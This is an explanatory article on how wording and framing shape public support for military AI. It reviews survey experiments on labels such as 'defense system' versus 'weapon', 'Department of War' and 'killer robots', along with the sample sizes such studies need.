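# How wording and framing affect public support for military uses of AI

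## Kinds of framing and how their effects are measured

Pollsters now ask the public about military AI, which broadly means any artificial intelligence (AI) system that armed forces use, from logistics software and satellite image analysis to weapons. Framing is the choice of words, reasons and facts that a pollster, politician or company uses to present such a system. Researchers disagree about how much framing affects public support. Support might shift with the name given to a weapon, a ministry or a purpose, or it might depend almost entirely on what the system does, who uses it and why.

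What the system does clearly counts for something. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as the human role shrank. In every country people liked one use least: a system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield with no human involved. That makes it an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. The questionnaire, though, called it an "AI-controlled defense system". Suppose a pollster put these two questions to the public:

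- Do you support or oppose the army's use of an AI-controlled defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without a human deciding on each attack?
- Do you support or oppose the army's use of an AI-controlled weapon that finds and destroys enemy units without a human deciding on each attack?

Suppose 45% of one group support an AI "defense system" and 37% of another support an AI "weapon" (invented figures). The 8-point gap could mean that people dislike the word "weapon", or that they took "defense system" to mean something that fires only when attacked, so the two groups were judging different machines. It could also be chance. If a different polling firm asked each question, the gap could come from differences in who responded.

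### Five ways to change the question

A label effect is a change in answers caused by using a different name for the same thing, but it can be hard to tell whether two names mean the same thing. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives two well-known examples. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. At the start of the Gulf War, a majority wanted "to use military force", and an equally large majority did not want "to engage in combat". Druckman treats such pairs as the same question only if the two versions are logically equivalent. "Forbid" and "not allow" are fairly clearly equivalent. The Gulf War pair is more doubtful, since a person can coherently want air strikes but no ground war. "Defense system" and "weapon" seem more like the Gulf War pair.

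Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different but logically equal ways. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In a group of 152 students, 72% chose a program that saves 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students saw the same programs described in deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program, although its outcome was the same in both versions.

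Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost feels slightly less important than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, which favors the sure option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

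The effect has held up, but at a smaller size. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that 36 teams who reran the problem together found an effect between 53% and 67% as large as the original. Gaines's own version, which presented the choice as COVID policy to 1,000 Americans in 2020, produced a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year did find an effect, though none as large as the original. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the result comes from imprecise wording, because a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with precise wording in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and still found the effect.

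For the battlefield system, an equivalence frame would tell one group that it picks the right target 95 times in 100 and the other group that it picks the wrong one 5 times in 100. The two groups may still not learn quite the same thing. Brugman (2025) points out in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that a speaker's choice between two equivalent statements hints at the speaker's view. An official who chooses to mention the 5 errors sounds worried, and a listener may reasonably take that into account.

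An emphasis frame stresses one consideration over others. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently when they hear about free speech than when they hear about public safety. A pollster could introduce the battlefield system as a way to keep soldiers out of danger or as a way of handing life-and-death decisions to a machine. Both descriptions may be true, but they aren't equivalent, so someone can support the system under one and oppose it under the other without contradiction. Brugman cites a review of political framing experiments in which about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame and the rest were emphasis frames. The general finding that framing changes opinion therefore rests mostly on experiments that gave people different reasons, which provide much less evidence about the effect of swapping synonyms.

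An information effect is a change in answers that comes from new facts rather than wording. In a January 2003 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The second question described a deadlier war, so the gap is a wording effect only in a loose sense, though people often cite it as one. Equivalence and information effects are easy to tell apart in the case of the battlefield system. If both groups learn the error rate, one as 95 hits and the other as 5 misses, any gap is an equivalence effect. If only one group learns it, the gap is an information effect. Emphasis and information are harder to separate, because "it protects soldiers" is both a reason and a factual claim that some respondents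 had not heard.

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which people use to form their own view. For example, a pollster might add to a question about a military AI system that the president backs it, and change nothing else. This can raise support among the president's supporters and lower it among the president's opponents while leaving the average unchanged, so a researcher who looks only at the total will miss the effect.

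### Why a word can change an answer

Survey researchers long thought that loaded wording persuades respondents to change their attitudes. If so, wording should mostly affect people who are less able to resist persuasion, namely those with less education and those without settled political views.

In a 1988 paper, *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Kenneth Rasinski of the survey organization NORC argued instead that even a small change of words can shift the meaning of a question, and with it the beliefs and feelings that people draw on to answer. "Law enforcement" may bring to mind police officers, traffic tickets and corruption, while "halting the rising crime rate" brings to mind a safer society. In spending questions of this kind from 1985, about 65% of Americans asked about "assistance to the poor" said that the country spent too little on it,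 compared with about 20% of those asked about "welfare", a word that for many people suggests waste and undeserving recipients. Such a gap does not require anyone to change their mind, because the two groups answered different questions, perhaps sincerely.

The accounts make different predictions about whose answers the wording will affect most, and Rasinski tested them. In 1984, 75% of college-educated respondents wanted more spending when asked about halting crime, and 54% did when asked about law enforcement. Among people whose education had ended with high school, the figures were 69% and 65%. The persuasion account predicts the reverse, with a larger effect on the less educated. However, the wording affected people who had not finished high school about as much as the college group. Some results also fit the persuasion account reasonably well. For example, adding an approving verb, as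 in "protecting Social Security", raised support by similar amounts in every group. Rasinski leaned toward the cognitive account but conceded that the evidence for it was indirect, since he inferred what respondents were thinking from their answers and never asked them.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) turned a similar idea into a general model. In this model, most people hold conflicting ideas about most political issues rather than finished opinions. They answer a survey question from whichever ideas come to mind first, and changing a word in the question changes which ideas do.

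This seems likely to happen with military AI, because few people have any experience of it. Jungherr and colleagues expected respondents to rely on beliefs they already had, and the results fit that expectation. The strongest predictor of support was whether a person thought AI in general was good for society, followed by hawkishness, a general readiness to see military force as legitimate. These correlations come from one survey and don't prove what respondents were thinking, but they suggest that the word "AI" may make some people think of chatbots, and the word "weapon" may make the same people think of war.

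If Rasinski is right, the people who heard "defense system" may have approved of something narrower than the actual machine. The invented 8-point gap would then not show that the public is gullible or that the new name had increased support for the machine itself. A single survey also cannot show whether such a gap would last after a few weeks or after people heard a rival message.

### Split-ballot experiments and comparisons between polls

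Researchers test whether wording affects support with a split-ballot experiment, a survey in which random halves of the sample get different wordings of one question. Because the halves are random, they should be alike in age, party, knowledge and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in support larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. If one version both renames the system and adds a reason for using it, the experiment measures only the combined effect of the two changes.

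Comparing two separate polls gives much weaker evidence. Moore's *Issue Framing in Polls*, an article for the polling firm Gallup, compares two surveys about the Iraq war conducted over nearly the same June days. In the ABC News/Washington Post poll, 58% wanted to keep US forces in Iraq, compared with 44% in the CNN/USA Today/Gallup poll. Moore plausibly attributes the difference to framing. But the first question set civil order against further US casualties, while the second set "many years" of troops against a fixed timetable. Because several phrases differed and different firms ran the polls, the comparison can't show how much each phrase affected the results. The two polls also used quite different wording to ask whether the war had been worth fighting or had been a mistake, and both found 53% on the negative side.

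Who answers a poll can affect its results more than how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, mentions an online poll, open to anyone who signed up, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center put the identically worded question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

Comparisons between polls are more useful when the polls agree. Roser collected five US surveys on AI, all with random samples, that differed in wording, date and answer options. The positive share was 9% in Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer that 37% of people chose, and 34% in Quinnipiac University's poll, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. All five found more Americans negative than positive. The surveys can't isolate the effect of any one phrase, but five different wordings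 probably didn't produce the same overall result by accident.

### How small a gap a study can find

Randomly splitting respondents into groups rules out most rival explanations for a difference in their answers, but the difference could still be due to chance. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) offers a simple measure for this problem, the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance of detecting. In a poll that compares two groups, this is the smallest true difference between them that a study of a given size would usually find. J-PAL, a research center that runs experiments on poverty programs, describes the usual conventions, under which a result is significant if chance alone would produce one like it no more than 5% of the time, and "usually" means in 80% of studies.

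The general formula, as the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* sets it out, is

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_C}+\frac{1}{N_T}}$$

where $N_C$ and $N_T$ are the sizes of the two groups and $\sigma$ is the spread of the answers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors that a gap must reach to be significant, and 0.84, the extra margin that gets a study over that bar 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $n$ people in each group the formula shrinks to

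$$\sqrt{\frac{3.92}{n}}$$

With 20 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 44 percentage points. With 500 it is about 9 points, and with 14,665 it is about 1.6. These figures are approximate. The detectable difference is somewhat smaller when support is far from 50% (about 7 points instead of 9 for groups of 500 if support is near 20%) and somewhat larger when a pollster has to weight the sample heavily.

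The same rule gives the number of people needed to detect a gap of a given size. Detecting the hypothetical 8-point gap between "defense system" and "weapon" takes a little over 600 people per wording, so a poll of 1,000 split in half would miss it more than one time in five. It takes an even larger sample to detect whether a word affects Democrats more than Republicans. If the two parties are equally large, the smallest detectable difference between their reactions is twice the smallest detectable gap for the whole sample, or about 18 points with 500 people per wording.

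Very small studies also produce misleading positive results. With 20 people per group, a gap has to reach roughly 31 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant result from a study of that size will overstate it at least threefold.

The rule also helps interpret results that show no clear effect. Gaines divided 1,000 people among three versions of the disease problem, or about 330 per version, which is enough to detect a difference of about 11 points. The study would very probably have detected an effect half as large as the original 50 points, so its 5-point result is surprising. But the sample was too small to distinguish a true 5-point effect from zero.

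A null result is more convincing if the same study can detect an effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) had 815 American participants. Most read articles about AI that had the same substance but used either human-like language (how the models "think") or plain technical language. A separate group of 97 read texts warning of catastrophe from AI. The study used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and can therefore support "no meaningful effect" instead of merely failing to reject it. The human-like wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the 13th was inconclusive. The warnings made readers markedly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but left some views unchanged, including views on who is to blame when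 an AI system does harm. The evidence on the warnings is weaker because it compares the same people's answers before and after reading, with no control group, and because the warnings supplied facts and arguments together.

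## "War", "military" and "defense" as names

The longest-running wording experiment on a military label is about government spending. The General Social Survey (GSS), a recurring NORC survey of American adults, has asked since 1973 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of 11 problems, including "the military, armaments, and defense". In 1984 NORC began giving a random part of the sample a list with shorter wording, which called that item "national defense".

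*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined the 15 surveys from those years, with about 29,330 respondents. The share of respondents who said "too little" was being spent was 0.7 percentage points lower for "the military, armaments, and defense" than for "national defense", a gap that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.087). In the same surveys, the share was 43.7 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". The five pairs below are those in which NORC changed the name of the spending area. The gap is the share answering "too little" under the original wording minus the share under the alternative.

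| Original wording | Alternative wording | Average gap (points) | Range across the 15 surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 | −4.4 to +1.5 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | +0.3 | −2.3 to +2.9 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 | −0.6 to +16.5 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 | +4.6 to +16.7 |
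| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 | −46.8 to −38.3 |

A sample this large would usually reveal a gap of 1.6 points, so any effect it missed is probably small. A rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 1.8 points in favor of "national defense" to 0.4 points in favor of the longer name.

Single surveys are much noisier. With roughly 1,000 people per version, one survey can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, so the results vary a lot from year to year. "National defense" led in nine surveys, trailed in five and tied in one. The gaps in 1986 and 2002 were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but 15 tests would produce two or more such results by chance about one time in six. The 2002 result is still interesting because it came from the first GSS after the attacks of September 11, 2001. "National defense" led by 3.5 points that year, but the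 lead had gone by 2004.

### Why "welfare" matters and "military" doesn't

In the GSS results, the word "assistance" seems to have no fixed effect on support. It raised support a great deal when it replaced "welfare" and had almost no effect when it replaced "foreign aid". It lowered support when the subject was cities, where "assistance to big cities" drew 26.3 points fewer "too little" answers than "solving the problems of the big cities".

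Rasinski's explanation, that a label brings particular beliefs to mind, does better. It fits the drug pair as well as the crime and welfare pairs: "dealing with drug addiction" sounds like a goal, while "drug rehabilitation" is a service for drug addicts, a group many people look down on. In all three pairs, someone can sincerely want more spending under one name and not under the other.

"The military, armaments, and defense" and "national defense" refer to the same armed forces and the same budget, and no large group of Americans admires one and despises the other. The same is true of "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries". This may explain why switching between the two military names changes answers so little, if a new name changes answers when it brings a different object or reputation to mind. But this is an inference from the pattern of results. Americans may instead hold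 firmer views on defense spending than on drug treatment, in which case no label would shift them much, and the GSS data can't separate these two explanations.

An average can also hide differences between groups in how they respond to wording. In 1985, 68% of conservatives wanted more spending on "dealing with drug addiction" but only 44% wanted more on "drug rehabilitation", while support among moderates was nearly the same for both (66% and 64%). Smith's figures for the military pair cover only the whole sample, so the average gap would still be close to zero if "armaments" had put off liberals and attracted conservatives in equal numbers.

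The experiment has a more basic flaw as a test of military names: both versions contain the word "defense". One version adds "the military" and "armaments", and the other adds "national". A respondent who heard the longer version could ignore its first half and answer the same question as everyone else. A clean test would compare "the military" alone with "national defense" alone. The GSS items also never used the word "war", and they were about budgets, so they give no direct evidence on whether a name changes support for using force or buying a particular weapon.

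Results from 1984 to 2004 may not hold today. Most of the gaps between wordings in the GSS were stable over those 20 years, but the one between "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement" shrank from 12.8 points in 1984 to 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the "rising" rate wasn't rising, since crime fell in the 1990s, or that "law enforcement" may have gained a better reputation. He could not test either explanation. The effects of military names could also change, particularly if politicians start to fight over the names.

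Recent polls contain much larger gaps between "defense" and "military" questions, and these are easy to misread as label effects. In May 2026, YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026) asked 1,104 American citizens about several kinds of federal spending. For "national defense", 34% wanted to increase spending and 29% wanted to cut it. For "U.S. military actions in foreign countries", 19% wanted to increase it and 47% wanted to cut it. The 15-point gap in support for an increase comes from the same people rating two different things. Someone who wants a well-armed military that stays at home would support more spending on the first and less on the second.

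Facts in the question also seem to matter a lot. When YouGov (2026) asked in July 2026 about raising "Department of Defense" spending from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, 30% were in favor and 55% were opposed. In the *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, 2026), conducted in the days after the November midterms, a majority favored higher defense spending. The dollar figures in YouGov's question probably explain part of the difference, though the two polls also differ in date and sample.

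### Renaming the Pentagon

On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the Department of Defense call itself the "Department of War". The change amounts to an uncontrolled experiment in wording, because the order gave the department no new forces or powers. Unlike "defense system" and "weapon", the two department names certainly refer to the same thing.

The administration's reasons for renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War are mostly about signaling. According to the order, the new name shows America's "ability and willingness to fight and win wars", while the old one suggested only defending, and adversaries will take note. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to go on offense, with "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell made a similar case in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress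 to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026) reports: "Words define the mission, and the mission drives everything else." The article points out that neither the order nor Parnell's statement includes any measurement of whether an ally or adversary has changed its behavior.

The Washington Post's editorial board liked the name for another reason, calling the change "a worthy blow against government euphemism". On this view, "war" is the more honest word because a department that bombs other countries does more than defend its own.

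These two defenses are hard to reconcile. If the Post is right, the new name describes what the department has always done, and a well-informed person should feel the same about its budget, wars and weapons under either name. If Hegseth is right, the new name signals that the department will behave differently, so a person who becomes more worried about military AI on hearing "Department of War" may be responding sensibly to news about how the Pentagon intends to use it.

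Critics object to the cost of the name change and the message it sends. Latin Times' *Republicans Push to Enshrine 'Department of War' Name in Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the plan to write the name into law "one of the dumbest things that has been done by this administration". The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put a minimal, gradual rollout at a few million dollars and a broad, rapid one at up to $125 million. A change in the law could cost hundreds of millions. The political scientists Don Casler and Robert Ralston see the change as superficial so far, but they worry about how soldiers will interpret it. Hegseth has defended service members accused of war crimes and shut the Pentagon office for preventing civilian harm. If troops take the new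 name to mean "anything goes", they argue, it could change how America fights.

The history of these names gives little support to either side. The original War Department dates to 1789, and Congress turned it into the Department of the Army in 1947. The Department of Defense was called the National Military Establishment until 1949. The new name therefore revives an old title for a different organization.

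The new name's legal status was still unsettled in the fall of 2026. The order makes "Department of War" a secondary title for certain uses within the executive branch, but "Department of Defense" remains the legal name until Congress changes it. On July 22 the House passed an annual defense bill that would make the change, by 216 votes to 212. The vote is a poor guide to what members think of the name, because the bill also includes $1.15 trillion in national security spending and a 5% to 7% pay raise for troops, according to Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). A Senate committee approved a bill with a similar provision by 18 votes to 9. As of October 26, Parnell was still urging Congress to keep the provision in the final version. A draft spending bill dated November 15, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of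 Defense* (2026), still uses the old name.

### What Americans think of the new name

Most Americans oppose renaming the Department of Defense the "Department of War". In a survey of 2,542 people soon after the order, 54% opposed the change, including 36% who opposed it strongly, and 22% supported it (Casler and Ralston, *Most Americans oppose the 'Department of War' rebranding*, Good Authority, 2025). The Reagan Foundation's 2025 poll found similar opposition but more support (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, *National Defense Survey*, 2025). YouGov's July 2026 poll also found similar opposition, with support close to Casler and Ralston's figure.

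| Survey | Dates | Respondents | In favor | Against | Undecided | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casler and Ralston | September to early November 2025 | 2,542 | 22% | 54% | 24% | 42% |
| Anderson and colleagues | October 23 to November 3, 2025 | 2,507 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 58% |
| YouGov | July 25 to 27, 2026 | 1,559 | 23% | 61% | 16% | 51% |

Opposition stays within 7 points across the three surveys, while support varies by 14, partly because the surveys differ in how many people were undecided. That doesn't explain all of the variation, since support is still 29%, 38% and 27% when undecided people are left out. The questions were also worded differently. Casler and Ralston told people that the department "has been renamed", while the Reagan Foundation (2025) put the change in a list of Pentagon "actions or policies" and asked whether people approved. The Reagan pollsters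 also did about two-fifths of their interviews by telephone. It's unclear which difference matters.

Approval of the change differed widely by party. In the Reagan survey, 58% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats approved (Defense One, 2025). In YouGov's poll, 90% of Democrats disapproved. Republican support was lukewarm even though a Republican president ordered the change, and 30% of Republicans disapproved in YouGov's poll.

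Casler and Ralston also asked whether people believed the administration's reasons for the new name. Only 20% agreed that it would make the US safer, while 54% disagreed. People split evenly, at 35% each, on whether it would make the military more lethal. The most popular claim was that it would "narrow the focus" of the department, with 45% agreeing, including 52% of Democrats, and 26% disagreeing. Casler and Ralston take this as some sympathy for the administration's case, but a Democrat who thinks the Pentagon should do disaster relief and diplomacy as well as fighting could agree with the statement and see the narrower focus as a reason to oppose the name.

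Hostility to warlike language doesn't seem to explain the opposition. In the Reagan survey, 47% approved of an order to restore a "warrior ethos" in the military and 40% disapproved. Only 23% thought the armed forces were too focused on warfighting, and 71% agreed that peace is more likely when the US military is the world's strongest, which is close to the "peace through strength" argument in Trump's order. Anderson and colleagues suggest that Americans are wary of initiatives that look political. The results are consistent with that, but the survey didn't ask people why they disapproved.

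### Opinion of a name and the effect of a name

All three surveys measure whether people like the name, not whether it changes support for what the Pentagon does. People's opinion of the name is a poor guide to its effect on that support.

Some people who dislike the name "Department of War" still support using military force. In the Reagan survey, 59% disapproved of the name, while 62% supported using military force against suspected drug traffickers in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 60% approved of the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have both disapproved of the name and supported force against suspected traffickers.

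The name "Department of War" might still lower support among people who hear it, even if they have no opinion of the name itself. In the welfare experiment, GSS respondents never said whether they liked the term "welfare", yet it moved their answers by 44 points. Conversely, people could tell a pollster that "Department of War" is crass and then judge a drone program exactly as they would have under the old name.

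Trends over time don't show whether the renaming affected confidence in the military. Military Times' *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 49% in the fall of 2025 to 41% a year later, the lowest in the eight years of the Reagan survey. That drop followed the renaming, but confidence had already fallen from 70% in 2018 to 49% in the first weeks of the new name. In the following year, the US also fought a war with Iran that 60% of Americans in YouGov's July poll thought was costing too much. The renaming might have had no effect on confidence.

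A split-ballot experiment could isolate the effect of the name. YouGov's July poll asked everyone about raising "Department of Defense" spending. Had it asked a random half about "Department of War" spending instead, any gap beyond chance would have shown how the name affects support for the increase. However, the poll's margin of error of 3.3 points implies that, after weighting, its 1,559 interviews carry about as much information as 880 unweighted ones. Split in half, the sample could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. If support differs as little between the two department names as it did between the two GSS wordings, detecting the effect would take about 80,000 people per name, far more than an ordinary poll interviews. A realistic study could find or rule out an effect of several points, which is probably what matters in practice.

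The experiment would work better with a third version that uses "the Pentagon", as the Reagan survey did in its question about the renaming. Suppose support for a military AI program were 45% under "Department of Defense", 45% under "the Pentagon" and 39% under "Department of War" (invented figures). That would suggest that "war" lowers support and that "defense" doesn't raise it. If support under "the Pentagon" were instead 39%, that would suggest that "defense" raises support, as the Post's argument about euphemism predicts.

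Even then, the cause of a gap would be uncertain. "Department of War" is a blunt name for the same department, but it is also Trump's name for it, so it may act as a party cue. Some respondents may also take it as evidence about how the department will fight, which is closer to an information effect. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by reporting results for each party, which requires a larger sample, and by asking respondents afterwards what they think the department's rules on civilian harm are. If people who saw "Department of War" expect looser rules, the name changed their beliefs about the facts.

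The same design can test "war" against "conflict" or "operation", but these words are harder to compare than two names for the same department. Readers may take "operation" to mean something shorter and smaller than a "war", much as Americans in 1991 may have distinguished "military force" from "combat". An experimenter can reduce this problem by describing the event in full, with the same troop numbers, duration and casualties in both versions, and changing only the noun. Any remaining gap in support would then be much closer to a pure label effect. It would also probably be smaller than the gap in a one-line poll question, because respondents would no longer rely mainly on the noun to judge the scale of the fighting.

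## What the weapon is called: "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its name was controversial from the start. In Forbes, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the coalition, of "scare tactics" in a debate about complex legal, moral and technical questions. Others worried that the phrase sounds like a comic book and makes the issue hard to take seriously.

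Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that a survey can test an assumption behind McNeal's charge. The name "killer robots" only works as a scare tactic if it makes people fear these weapons more.

### Carpenter's 2013 test

In May 2013 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans two questions for Carpenter (2013), whose *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives the exact wording. For the first question, YouGov told everyone that a human controlled existing drones but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that choose targets and fire on their own. It then asked half the sample how they felt about using "robotic weapons" of this kind in war, and the other half about "lethal robots". For the second question, it asked one half whether they supported "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and the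 other half whether they supported "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". It told both halves that the campaign wanted a treaty to keep a human involved in every decision to kill.

Overall, 55% opposed the weapons (39% strongly), 26% favored them and 18% were unsure, while 53% supported the campaign and 19% opposed it. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording had almost no effect on either question, and that the differences were within the survey's margin of error. She concluded that NGOs were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

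The survey was too small to show that the label has no effect. With 500 people per wording, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, or about 10 after weighting. The stated 3.6-point margin of error applies to a single percentage from the whole sample. The margin for a gap between the two halves is about 7 points, so even if the survey found no gap, the true effect could be several points in either direction. If "killer robots" raised opposition from 52% to 58%, a survey of this size would miss the change more than half the time. Reliably detecting a 3-point effect would take more than 4,000 people per wording.

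But the survey is good evidence against the strong version of McNeal's charge, that the name creates most of the fear. If it did, the half who heard the drier terms would have been far less opposed, and the survey would almost certainly have detected a gap of 20 points. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), a later poll for the campaign itself, also found majority opposition without the dramatic label, with 61% of adults opposed to the use of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and 22% in support.

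Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. She reported in Good Authority in 2014 that very few opponents mentioned a robot uprising. Most gave moral reasons, such as machines' lack of a conscience or the danger to civilians. These explanations fit her conclusion, but people are often unaware of how a word has influenced them. Someone who says the country spends too much on "welfare" will probably cite waste, not the question's use of "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor".

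Active-duty troops were the most opposed group, at 73%, according to the university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). Soldiers seem unlikely to get their idea of a weapon from a campaign slogan, but a sample of 1,000 Americans contains few soldiers, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### Robots as agents

The other problem with the test is that the two wordings were so similar. "Robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" both describe a robot that kills. Respondents weren't asked what they thought of "killer robots" as weapons, since the phrase appeared only in the campaign's name, right before a sober description of its goal. Similarly, Millar and Moon, in their paper on autonomous weapons, *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, aren't surprised by the null result, because "killer" was buried in a longer phrase and "lethal"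 can be a neutral word, as in "lethal dose".

Millar and Moon, who both work on robot ethics, still expect robot language to matter because people readily treat machines as if they had minds. A question that gives a weapon a social role, such as soldier or guardian, may therefore lead respondents to judge it as an agent rather than as equipment. In one experiment they cite, a talking robot called Robovie chatted with participants and then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Participants held it less responsible than a person but more responsible than a vending machine, and half thought it was conscious. In another experiment, people hesitated longer before crushing a small bug-like robot with a mallet if they had heard a story about it, such as that it had a name and liked to play.

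These results don't predict whether the word "robot" would raise or lower support for a weapon. People blamed Robovie but sympathized with the bug-like robot, so a "killer robot" might horrify people while a "robot guard" reassures them. Both experiments also showed people a physical robot, which is a much stronger prompt than two words in a questionnaire. The closest evidence on words alone is the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which human-like descriptions of AI made little or no difference to readers' views. Millar and Moon call for more research on whether the bias is significant in practice.

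If the name has an effect, it might appear on questions that Carpenter didn't ask. Someone who pictures the weapon as an agent may oppose it no more than anyone else, but may blame the machine more, and the commander who deployed it less, when it kills civilians.

### Science fiction

Critics of the label also worry about the films it brings to mind. Defense analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if the Terminator films had never existed. Millar and Moon coined "Terminator Bias" for the risk that people who know little about a weapon will answer questions about it with the film in mind.

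Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested this idea too, as they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they had the films fresh in mind, and half were asked afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the "killer robots" label. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most avid viewers.

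The evidence for the result among science fiction fans is weaker than the evidence for the overall null result. Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched, and fans may differ from others in age or interest in technology. The avid viewers were also a small group. If they made up a fifth of the sample, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more among them, so a statistically significant estimate is likely to be too large.

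Young and Carpenter's result on labels may not independently confirm Carpenter's 2013 test. That test was already part of a project on popular culture, and Young and Carpenter don't make clear whether their 1,000 respondents were new. If they were the same people, the result comes from a second analysis of the same survey.

Survey experiments of this kind also miss slower effects that a name could have. Carpenter thought the term "killer robots" did affect media coverage, and campaigners told her they had always meant it mainly to attract journalists. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, another post on the same blog, she adds that reporters and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing. A name that gets the subject into the news, with a picture of the Terminator above the article, could change opinion over several years even if hearing it once in a questionnaire has no effect.

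### "Drone", "algorithm" and "AI"

Apparently no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 varies the name of an autonomous weapon, but research on related technologies gives some idea of what to expect.

In 2013, the year McNeal objected to "killer robots", the drone industry wanted people to say "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) or "unmanned aerial system" instead of "drone", according to Stanley (2013) in *"Drones" vs "UAVs"*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union. *A Drone by Any Other Name* (2018) describes surveys of 877 Americans that randomly used one of these three names or "aerial robot". Although 92% of respondents had heard of drones and 33% of aerial robots, the name made no significant difference to support. Support depended much more on the aircraft's purpose. People liked environmental uses and disliked security ones, and each accounted for 7 to 8% of the variation in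 support, compared with well under 1% for any of the names. With roughly 220 people per name, the surveys could have missed a small effect. They also mostly measured opinions about civilian uses, where people may have less reason to look for hidden meaning in a name.

Names for AI itself have had larger effects. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments, mainly with British participants. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". People saw "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms and as less controllable than a "computer", a "computer program" or a "robot".

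Those impressions had little influence on judgments of performance. The same people rated how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. No term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.8 between the best-rated and worst-rated tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to treat all ten terms as "not a human", in which case a different question might have shown larger effects.

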